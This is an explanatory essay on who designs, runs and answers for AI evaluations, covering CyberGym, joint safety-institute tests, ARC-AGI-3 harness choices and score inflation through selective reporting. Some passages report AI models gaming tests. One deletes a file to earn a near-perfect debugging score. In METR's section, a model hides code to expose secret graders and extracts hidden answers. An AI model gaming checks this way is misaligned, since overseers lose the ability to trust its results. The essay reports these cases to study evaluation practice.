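# Who designs AI evaluations, who runs them, and who answers for the results

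## What is the difference between developing an AI evaluation and conducting one?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. AI companies use evaluations to help decide whether to release a model, and governments use them to help determine whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Developing an evaluation means deciding what to measure and creating the tasks, the software the model works in, and the rule that turns its answers into a score. Conducting an evaluation means running that test on a particular model and producing a result.

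Developing an AI evaluation is like writing a school exam, and conducting one is like giving the exam to pupils. An exam board and a school can each do their part without knowing much about the other's work. The same is roughly true of a multiple-choice quiz for a language model, but often not of harder tests. In the policy memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) called the boundary between developing, conducting and interpreting evaluations "blurry" in at least some cases. They gave two reasons. First, reading a result correctly can require detailed knowledge of how the test's developers built it. Second, developers can find some methods for drawing out a model's abilities only by trial and error on that particular model, so they need about as much access to it as the people who conduct the test.

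### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can find flaws in software. A real test of roughly this kind exists. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 old security flaws from 188 open-source projects, all of them flaws that Google's automated bug-hunting service had caught and the projects had then patched. For each flaw the model receives the program's code from before the patch and a short description of the problem, and it has to write an input that sets the flaw off. It can submit an attempt to a working copy of the program, read the output, and try again. An attempt succeeds if it crashes the old version and does not crash the patched one. (An input that crashes both has probably hit some other flaw.)

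Much has to be decided before anyone writes a task. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues, who design security evaluations at Pattern Labs, recommend starting with the decision that the result will inform, then working out who might do harm and how, which abilities would make the difference to them, and what level of ability would be dangerous. In their worked example, a decision-maker worries about software developers who attack critical infrastructure from inside their own workplace. An insider needs little help researching the target, so the evaluation can leave that ability out. The resulting threshold is that the model can write code that spreads through the network and does damage 10% of the time. Gekker and colleagues want people to agree on the threshold during design, because an argument about what counts as dangerous does far more harm once the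 scores are in.

For the flaw-finding test, the whole sequence runs as follows.

| Step | What it involves here | Kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a risk | Attackers might use the model to find flaws before anyone fixes them | Design |
| Turn it into a question | Given a program's code, can the model produce an input that triggers a flaw, and how often would be too often? | Design |
| Write the tasks | Pick old flaws with known fixes, and describe each one | Design |
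| Build the environment | Package each vulnerable program so that the model can attack it safely | Design |
| Build the harness | Choose the prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits around the model | Either |
| Set the scoring rule | Crash before the patch, no crash after it | Design |
| Elicit | Adjust prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can | Either |
| Run | Give the model every task and keep the logs | Running |
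| Score | Apply the rule to each attempt | Running, or either if grading takes judgement |
| Interpret | Work out what the success rate says about the risk | Either |
| Report | Publish the score with the settings behind it | Running |
| Decide | Release the model, restrict it or hold it back | Neither |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted separate guidance for developing evaluations and for conducting them. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on selecting and running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, meant for use on many models. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second NIST draft, about organisations building their own evaluations.

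Developing and conducting an evaluation overlap once the steps are written out. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI testing bodies, excludes building evaluations from its scope. Yet its first instruction under "implementing and running" is to design the protocol, which means deciding which items to include and how to format prompts, query the model and score its answers. Evaluators who follow the guide may even refine a scoring rubric after seeing early answers. The guide also treats elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can) as part of running an evaluation, whereas Thurnherr and colleagues treat constructing an elicitation method as part of development.

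Gekker and colleagues draw the line differently again. They count a time limit, or a cap on the number of answers a model may submit, as part of a test's design, but not the number of runs or a cap on messages. It's hard to see a deep difference between a time limit and a message limit, since both cut off a slow solver.

Choices of this sort can change a score substantially. On CyberGym, GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7% of tasks with extended reasoning off and 22.0% with it on, under the same scoring rule. The benchmark also has four levels. At level 0, the model gets only the code and can look for any flaw. Level 1, the main setting, adds a description of the flaw, level 2 adds a trace of the crash, and level 3 adds the patch. Only level 0 tests whether a model can find a flaw, whereas level 1 tests whether it can reproduce one that somebody else found. A person who picks a level on the day of the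 run is therefore deciding what the evaluation measures, which is a design decision.

### The parties, and two overlaps that people confuse

This sequence involves five parties. The model developer trains the AI system. The test designer decides what the evaluation measures and builds its tasks, environment and scoring rule. The test runner executes it on a given model and produces the score. A funder pays, and the bill can be large. Wang and colleagues spent over $40,000 on access to commercial models and 1,000 hours on high-end processors just to run their test, not counting the work of building it. Finally, someone acts on the result, such as an executive deciding on a release or an official deciding whether a model needs tighter access controls.

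One organisation can fill several of these roles. Complaints that AI companies "mark their own homework" tend to conflate two overlaps that can occur independently. In one, the same organisation designs and runs the test. In the other, the model's developer designs the test, runs it or does both.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley designed the CyberGym benchmark and ran it to produce the original results. The team tested eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but neither company designed the benchmark or ran it for those results.

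Only the second overlap occurred when Anthropic ran the Berkeley team's test on its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. According to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), Anthropic reported a success rate of 83%, against 67% for the best comparison model it listed, and produced its own figures on its own harness. Anthropic hadn't written the tasks or the scoring rule, but by using its own harness it took over one of the steps that could count as design. The best result in the Berkeley paper was 22%. Most of the increase to 83% surely reflects better models, but the two scores alone can't show how much of it came from the harness.

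A developer can run an evaluation on its own models and still have the evaluation's designers check the results. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic says that all models ran on an identical harness with a budget of 300 turns. It ran the Claude models itself, then gave every result and transcript to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

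When a company builds a test and runs it on its own model, it develops the evaluation, conducts it and supplies the model. These roles are mostly separate in a programme that NIST (2026) launched in July. Outside "data providers" submit an unpublished dataset and a task, "model providers" submit models, and NIST tests the models on the datasets. The separation isn't total, because NIST supplies metrics and scoring and intends to develop tests with its outside collaborators. The programme opened with three tests and results from a single model.

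The overlaps cause different problems. A designer who also judges the results can misjudge them even with no money at stake. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) advises that where people rate a system's outputs, the person who designed the evaluation should not be the one rating, since their hypotheses and expectations may bias them. A developer that tests itself has an interest in the result. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), warned that organisations evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders, though it also said they have better access to the relevant material. If the developer hires an outside firm to design and run everything, the developer no longer does either job, but the same firm still does both.

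### Who answers for a wrong score

In everyday political talk, "accountability" can mean almost any institutional virtue. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a standard source in the study of public administration, Bovens defines it more narrowly as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Establishing accountability therefore requires naming who explains, to whom, and with what consequence. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body, and the consequence might be a fine or a ruined reputation.

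Under this definition, a developer is accountable for its test scores only if a specific body can question it about them and its answers may have consequences. Publishing the scores in a system card, the report that companies issue alongside a new model, is transparent, but is not enough to make the developer accountable.

It can be hard to say who should explain a misleading result from an AI evaluation, because the fault can lie in the test, in how it was run, or in how the score was interpreted. Gekker and colleagues describe a faulty test in which a debugging task awarded points for output that matched the contents of a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, returned an empty answer and earned a nearly perfect score. Running the test more carefully would not have removed the loophole.

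A sound test can give misleading results if it is run badly. NAAIMES warns that whoever hosts a model may serve it in a degraded state, for instance over-compressed or with its chat format misconfigured, and that summary scores may not reveal the problem. The model then looks weaker than it is.

People can misread an evaluation's results even when the test is sound and was run correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were close to their maximum possible score. That left little room for a difference to show, so readers could easily miss that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

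These cases look alike to someone who sees only the published number. The main way to tell them apart is to have a second team run the same test on the same model and compare the scores. If the scores clearly differ, one of the runs may be at fault. If they match and the conclusion still turns out wrong, the problem is more likely to be in the test or in how the result was interpreted, though this isn't proof, because two teams can make the same mistake. When one team has written the test, run it and announced what the result means, outsiders can't make this comparison unless the team shares its tasks and logs.

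Two parties rarely publish results for the same model on the same benchmark. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 reported results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Some unpublished reruns must exist, but readers can't use them to judge the published score.

Dividing the roles among more organisations makes faults easier to locate, but it also creates what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what to work that passed through many people. A designer, a runner and a developer in three organisations can each blame the other two. The same can happen when a test does harm, as with the AI security tests that reached real companies in 2026. A single team that did everything is easier to call to account, because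 a court or regulator can hold the whole organisation responsible without first working out who inside it erred, although they may never learn which step needs fixing.

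## Why do the same people usually do both?

A test is easy to hand over when everything that matters about it fits in a file. A multiple-choice question set comes close, because a computer can mark the answers against a key.

Several governments' AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, came fairly close to this in February 2025, when they tested whether the safeguards of two AI models held up in ten languages. They translated about 700 English prompts from three existing sets, which came from the industry consortium MLCommons, a Japanese research centre and a project at Meta (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). Singapore's institute ran the prompts in all ten languages. Japan and Australia then reran the Japanese and Mandarin Chinese versions, with the same settings on slightly different systems.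 Anyone can download the two models, so the institutes didn't have to ask a company for access.

Even here, the team running the tests did some of the design. Singapore's team first experimented with the models' settings and the instructions for a third model that graded the responses. A request for help with money laundering has no answer key, so people also had to judge the responses. After discussing awkward cases, they added a "not applicable" category. This difficulty is common. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, multiple-choice answers are easy to score automatically, but open-ended questions give a much fuller picture of what a model can do. Open-ended questions need a marking guide, and someone has to keep adjusting the grading model's instructions until it applies the guide properly.

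### What the file leaves out

Long tasks for AI agents (models that plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools) are much harder to hand over. Before UK AISI gets access to a new model, it writes down the tasks, the comparison scores, the scoring method and a draft of the report. It leaves the final prompts, tool setup and settings open because its staff work those out by experimenting with the model. They experiment on separate tasks from the ones they score, since tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the result. A designer without access to the model therefore has to leave part of the test for the runner to finish.

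UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives an example from July 2025, when institutes from the UK, Australia and the EU set two models a series of hacking challenges. One model became less accurate as the testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes output more random, while the other barely changed. Doubling the amount of text the models could use per attempt produced almost no extra successes, though UK AISI cautions that too low a limit might hold back a stronger model. It recommends trying out settings on a few tasks before each full run, which means a designer can specify the procedure in advance but can't know which settings it will favour until someone runs it.

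How much access the designer needs also depends on how the company will release the model. If anyone can download it, people with bad intentions can retrain it. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that anyone designing a misuse test for such a model must be able to retrain it too.

Interpreting the score afterwards takes knowledge of how the test works. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the other half of the July 2025 exercise, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Some tasks were innocent requests that an agent could handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password. An agent failed if it did something harmful, refused to help or couldn't get the tools to work. In English, agents broke down on around 30% of the innocent tasks, so someone who saw only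 the pass rate could easily mistake clumsiness for dangerous behaviour.

Outsiders can recover some of this knowledge if they get the logs. Five institutes shared the work of reading agents' logs from hacking challenges taken from two public benchmarks. They found that the agents had run into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

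An agent test is also software, and somebody has to keep it working. For the fraud and leakage tasks, the institutes used simulated tools, partly so that no agent could do real damage. One tool imitated the search function of GitHub, a site for sharing code, but didn't support a common way of typing a search that agents often used anyway. Each language had its own versions of 132 tools, and renaming one meant changing every task and every other tool that referred to it. The testers updated some tools after test runs but couldn't fix them all. When one team writes and runs the test, an engineer can repair a tool and restart the test the same afternoon, whereas two organisations need a bug report, a new version, and an agreement about which earlier runs still count.

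### Scarce access, people and time

If one organisation designs an evaluation and another runs it, both need things that are already hard for one to get, most obviously access to unreleased models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) traces the leading AI companies' control over testing to the information they hold and protect. These companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, and what the public learns.

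UK AISI's list of what an outside evaluator needs includes a version of the model that the company hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to retrain the model, and regular discussions with the company's own testers. A company that hesitates to give all this to one outside organisation will probably hesitate more to give it to a second.

Evaluators also have secrets to keep, and every handover of a test from one group to another increases the number of people who know them. UK AISI wants guarantees that companies won't record its test queries, and it doesn't want to reveal its full method to them. Internally, it restricts information to staff who need it and uses code names for companies and for tests of unreleased models.

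Some tests also draw on classified information, for example about existing engineered pathogens. Thurnherr and colleagues say that private firms would struggle to develop tests from classified material on a large scale, and couldn't do so at all with the most sensitive material. They also warn against exaggerating the problem. Much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, because a test can measure how well a model explains laboratory methods or helps with a failed experiment. A shortage of people may limit that work more than secrecy does, since few know how to develop biosecurity evaluations. Whoever builds one is therefore an obvious choice to run it.

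Release schedules are another reason. UK AISI aims to finish automated tests in a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with manual elicitation take one to two weeks, and the most intensive ones, which can include long sessions with outside experts or studies of human users, can take several. When a company is about to release a model, there is little time to teach another organisation how a test works. But that organisation could learn most of it before the model arrives, so tight deadlines are a better argument against handing over a test late than against having a separate organisation run it. UK AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, which would allow more time, though how similar that model has to be is an open question.

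More money, more trained staff or a legal right of access would ease most of these shortages. Evaluators would still need to adjust a hard test to the model they are testing, so elicitation seems the hardest cause to remove.

### Four ways to assign the design work

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements for developing evaluations.

| Who develops the evaluation | Advantages | Disadvantages |
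| --- | --- | --- |
| A government institute | Security, independence, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to help other evaluators grow |
| A government institute with contractors | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive, and takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants from governments or AI companies | More evaluators, more replication, room to experiment | Less quality control and public accountability |
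| The AI company | Expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest, less quality control and oversight |

To choose among them, the memo adapts a framework from *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which drew it from nine evaluation regimes in other industries. Its abstract refers to nine criteria, but the body lists eight. Four concern the risk: how specialised the knowledge is, how sensitive the information is, how urgent the test is, and how strong an incentive the test's developer has to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much model access it requires, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

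A decision-maker first rules out anyone without the necessary skills, clearance, model access or money, then decides who among the rest is suitable. That depends on who can produce a working test fastest and who is independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. A developer with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body would notice a bad test soon enough.

The appendix applies this to three cases. One is a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for making advanced biological weapons. The testers would need almost full access to the model's internal workings, and perhaps classified information. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should develop this test in-house.

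Another case is help with biological weapons that relies only on unclassified knowledge. Testers use a human uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a relevant task with the model's help. Developing such a study takes expertise in biology but no secrets or special access. The memo recommends that governments fund several third parties to develop these studies, and possibly also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for the remaining case, cyber misuse, where testers attack the model through its ordinary inputs and outputs.

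Thurnherr and colleagues rate the potential harm as high in all three cases, so the size of the harm can't explain why the recommendations differ. The differences come mostly from secrecy and access, so the conclusions depend on how much access a test needs, and the cyber case looks weak on this point. Evaluators can check whether a public model's safeguards hold with ordinary access, but UK AISI wants the version that doesn't refuse when it tests what the model could do without them.

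The biology study may also be harder than Thurnherr and colleagues expect. They think it will be fairly cheap to develop because it involves no lengthy technical work, but UK AISI describes human studies as time-consuming and in need of such careful design and analysis that it can't use them for every risk. Some of that burden falls on whoever runs the study, and the sorting process assigns only the development. A government could follow the process exactly, pay a university to write an excellent test, and leave the AI company to run it.

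### Who designed and who ran the joint tests

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that countries could specialise too. Institutes in countries with leading AI companies would develop and run critical tests on behalf of other countries. Governments have some experience of sharing the work. The February and July 2025 exercises followed a pilot in November 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the published reports on all three to establish who did what, and does the same for twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025.

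Their analysis separates two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test depends on. Combining the two gives four configurations.

| Configuration | Who controls what | Example | African projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extractive collaboration | Others control the infrastructure and most or all of the design | Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that a Barcelona team designed and ran | 4 |
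| Dependent innovation | The evaluator controls the design but not the infrastructure | The African research community Masakhane built a benchmark called Uhura and tested models through company services, with free credits from OpenAI | 5 |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator controls the design and at least part of the infrastructure, but has few resources | South African universities built a collection of labelled tweets with their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers | 3 |
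| Execution without design | The evaluator runs tests that others designed | The EU's AI Office ran hacking challenges in July 2025 | 0 |

A team can design and run an evaluation without controlling the infrastructure it would need to run it again. The Uhura team designed and ran its own benchmark, but OpenAI and Anthropic could have ended the team's access at any time.

Adan and colleagues found that control over the design alone never gave an African team more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, as they acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It also depends on their choice to treat a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but a technology company's free credits as only partly so, since the company can withdraw them. They therefore rate Sunbird AI in Uganda, with a grant from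 the Hewlett Foundation, as highly independent, and Lelapa AI in South Africa, with credits from Microsoft, as partially independent. The distinction seems reasonable, but it is based on what a provider could do, not on anything Microsoft did. Hardware is not always the obstacle, either. The Barcelona study needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, and the African hospitals still had no part in designing or running it.

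Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading the joint exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and the UK did so in all three exercises. The United States led and ran tests alongside them in the pilot, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* confirms. Japan did so in February 2025, when it led the language tests with Singapore, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran models at least once without leading. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs.

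Anyone could download the two models, so limited access can't explain why Singapore ran everything in February 2025. The more likely reason is that having one team use the same settings made results in the ten languages easier to compare, though shortages of computing power or staff elsewhere may also have played a part.

Kenya's role changed between the two exercises of 2025. In February its researchers judged the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis for that language. In July they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Four non-lead institutes contributed substantially to the July design, and of the four, only Kenya's has no record of running a model.

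So one institute wrote ten tasks and another ran them. A weakness of this arrangement was that the Kenyan researchers, who were well placed to notice grading errors in Kiswahili, didn't control the automated graders. Those graders disagreed with human judges most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused the errors. The effect was limited because the published pass rates came from the human judgements, which in Kiswahili were Kenya's own.

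All of this comes from public documents, and "none recorded" means only that no report mentions a role. The pilot report names only its three leaders. Reports may also describe leaders' work more fully than other people's, making the leaders look more dominant than they were. The two datasets also overlap, because two of the twelve African projects are Kenya's part in the 2025 exercises.

Some of the labels could have been different. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking challenges, but Adan and colleagues credit it with no design work. They credit South Korea with design work, partly for trying different temperatures and model sizes. Yet UK AISI reports that each of the three institutes running the hacking challenges varied different settings, which sounds like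 much the same activity.

Japan is a more serious problem for the main finding. Adan and colleagues list it as an ordinary contributor in July 2025, with no documented runs, and UK AISI names only Singapore and itself as leaders. But the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), on an Australian government website, says Japan led the exercise with Singapore and UK AISI. If that is right, at least one institute led an exercise with no record that it ran the models.

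Documents also can't show whether an institute chose its role. Canada is rich but did much the same work as Kenya in the February exercise, so national income alone doesn't decide who runs the models. Both may have agreed to specialise. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how they negotiated their roles.

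## How much can a result change when a test's designers also run it?

Anyone who runs an AI test must decide what the written test leaves open, such as the prompt, the tools and how much text the model may produce. Someone who also designed the test can change the rest too, including which tasks count and what earns a point.

Suppose a model attempts 500 tasks once each and solves 300, for a score of 60%. Whoever runs the test could change that score in several ways.

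| Choice | What it can do to the 60% |
| --- | --- |
| Retries | A second attempt at each failed task can raise the score to as much as 84% |
| Excluded tasks | Removing 25 failed tasks as faulty raises it to 63.2% |
| Cheating | If the model cheated on 30 of the 300 tasks it passed, the score is 54% with those counted as failures and 57.4% with them removed |
| Prompt, tools, memory, token budget (a cap on how much text the model may use) | No general rule, because it depends on the model. Extended reasoning nearly tripled GPT-5's score on CyberGym |

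Any of these decisions can be right. The safety institutes, for example, found faulty tasks when they read agents' logs from hacking challenges. The danger is in making the decision after seeing the score. A designer who expected 70% will probably search the failures for broken tasks and find some, while one who expected 50% may not look. Few people search the successes for tasks that were too easy. Each correction may be defensible, but together they pull the score towards what the designer expected.

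An outsider who runs the test can fall into the same habit with prompts and settings. But a designer who runs it can also remove a task or rewrite the scoring rule without anyone's agreement, while an outsider normally has to ask the designer, which takes time and leaves a record.

In one education trial, leaving out a single exam question cut the estimated benefit of the teaching programme by 40%. This result comes from a reanalysis of 15 trials, which Gilbert and Soland (2026) cite in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*.

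### What luck alone can add

Even settings that make no difference to a model can raise its published score, if the runner tries several and reports the best.

Suppose the model's true success rate is 60%. Its score on a test of 500 tasks will vary by chance from run to run, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. About two-thirds of runs will score within 2.2 points of 60%.

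Now suppose the runner tries ten equally good prompts, whose scores differ only by luck, and publishes the highest score. On average, the highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard errors above the mean. That is 3.4 points here, so the published score will average 63.4%. Choosing the better of two prompts would add 1.2 points, and the best of a hundred would add 5.5.

A margin of error doesn't protect the reader when only the best of several runs is reported. The 95% interval from a single run has about a one in forty chance of lying entirely above the true score of 60%, but for the best of ten runs the chance is more than one in five.

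The 3.4-point figure applies if the ten scores are fully independent, which is close to the worst case. If the runner uses the same 500 tasks every time, and some are easy for the model and others hard, the scores vary less. Say the model solves 300 of the tasks 90% of the time and the other 200 only 15% of the time. Its overall rate is still 60%, but the variation between runs falls to 1.4 points, and picking the best of ten runs adds only 2.2 points.

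If the runner tries the winning prompt on new tasks, the score will average 60% again, because the gain was luck. This is why UK AISI's practice of tuning on separate tasks matters. A company benefits from the same kind of luck when it tries many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best. A runner who would prefer a dangerous capability to look weak can instead report the lowest of ten scores, which lowers the result by 3.4 points.

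Anyone free to run a test repeatedly and choose what to publish can do this, even if they didn't design the test. A difference of a few points matters little unless two models have close scores or a score is near a threshold. Settings that do affect the model can change a score much more.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that designs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, runs them on new models and publishes the scores. In the third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score measures how efficiently the model plays relative to people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model solved 60% of the games.

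At first, ARC Prize's official leaderboard used one bare harness for every model. The Decoder reported that the aim was to measure the model's own intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who build software around it. A trial with Duke University supported this caution. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew about and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

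The bare harness could also lower a model's score. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the same model had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

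OpenAI built its own version of the harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The company had good technical reasons for both changes, which match how it runs the model in its own products. But it looked for a fault because the score was low, and a company has much less reason to investigate a surprisingly high score. Its researchers add that they had traced a surprisingly low score to a generic harness before.

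By September, ARC Prize was running two harnesses itself. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, including stored reasoning that outsiders can't read. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results for OpenAI's next flagship model at six levels of reasoning effort on unpublished games.

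| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, each the best of six. Choosing the best score hardly matters for the Provider Adapter, because its scores span only 3.2 points. The Standard scores span 45 points, which is surely too much to be luck. But in the Standard column, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so it's hard to tell how much of that difference is chance.

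The same policy leaves many decisions to the runner. For each new model, ARC Prize sets the reasoning levels and token limits. By default it gives the model no extra tools, such as a way to run code. It may leave out a reasoning level if the connection to the model keeps failing, and it promises to explain any omission. It also limits each run on unpublished tasks to $10,000, yet the Astra runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791. ARC Prize may have made an exception, it may count the cost differently, or the policy may be out of date.

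Both headline scores are correct, but they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter better shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score, which came from the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that figure spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The apparent gain was 92 points. With both models on the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points, so the change of harness accounted for about 37.

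ARC Prize designed the benchmark, ran it under both harnesses and scored it. OpenAI designed the memory features that one harness relied on, but didn't run the test for these results. ARC Prize added the second harness after a tested company had publicly criticised the first, so the rules changed after the scores were known. The change did little harm because ARC Prize kept the old harness, published both sets of scores and said it would label both in future. If it had switched harnesses without saying so, readers would have seen a jump from 7.8% to 99.9% and credited all of it to the model.

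### Three ways to count cheating

The scoring rule can affect a result as much as the harness. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in a draft submission to expose the secret checks that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

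METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same model and tasks. Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure gives no credit for tasks the model might have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for a skill the model hasn't shown. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

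METR designed the tasks, ran them and decided which attempts were cheating. It believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so it both influenced how much cheating there was and chose how to count it. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, including its unedited reasoning, and had to approve the text before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

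METR had a standard rule, which limited its freedom to choose the estimate it preferred. It could have applied the rule and published only the result, 11.3 hours. By also publishing the other two estimates, METR showed readers that the result depended mainly on the rule. Those estimates also weakened METR's own measurement, so it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

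### What other fields have measured

ARC Prize and METR published results that were awkward for their own tests, so neither case is evidence that designers favour a particular number. To find out whether people with a stake in a result make choices in their own favour, researchers need to compare many results from people with a stake and people without one. They have done this in forensic psychology and education.

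Whoever designed an AI benchmark may want to show that the benchmark works. This is easy to confuse with the stake a company may have in showing that the model it trained works.

Clinicians in forensic psychology use questionnaires and scoring systems to estimate whether a prisoner or patient will become violent. The people who design these tools sometimes also test them, and can earn money from manuals, training and court appearances. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) gathered 83 studies of nine common tools, covering 30,165 people. They compared studies that a designer of the tool had helped write with studies by other researchers.

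Accuracy was measured with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool had flagged someone who later offended, divided by the odds that it had flagged someone who didn't. A useless tool scores 1. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. If a tool flagged half of the people who didn't offend, it would flag 86% of those who did at the designers' ratio and 75% at the independent ratio.

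The evidence is weaker than it appears from those numbers. Only 12 groups of people came from designers' studies, compared with 92 from independent ones. When Singh and colleagues allowed for the type of offence and for the age and ethnicity of the people studied, the estimated gap didn't shrink, but it was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. The result also depended on counting people whom a tool rated as "moderate" risk as flagged, as the main analysis did. When Singh and colleagues counted them as unflagged, they found no clear difference between designers' studies and independent ones.

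Earlier reviews disagreed as well. One, whose authors had designed two of the tools, found that designers and outsiders got similar results. Singh and colleagues criticised that review for offering no statistical tests. They also found that none of the 25 studies by a tool's designer or translator disclosed the conflict of interest, though six of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures.

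Education research comes closer to AI testing because its studies use a test (an exam that measures what pupils learned) to evaluate a product (a teaching programme). Cheung and Slavin (2016) examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes. According to the abstract in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), programmes appeared to have roughly twice the effect when the experimenters had made the exam. Effects were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished documents, so a small, published study whose experimenters made the exam could mislead for several reasons.

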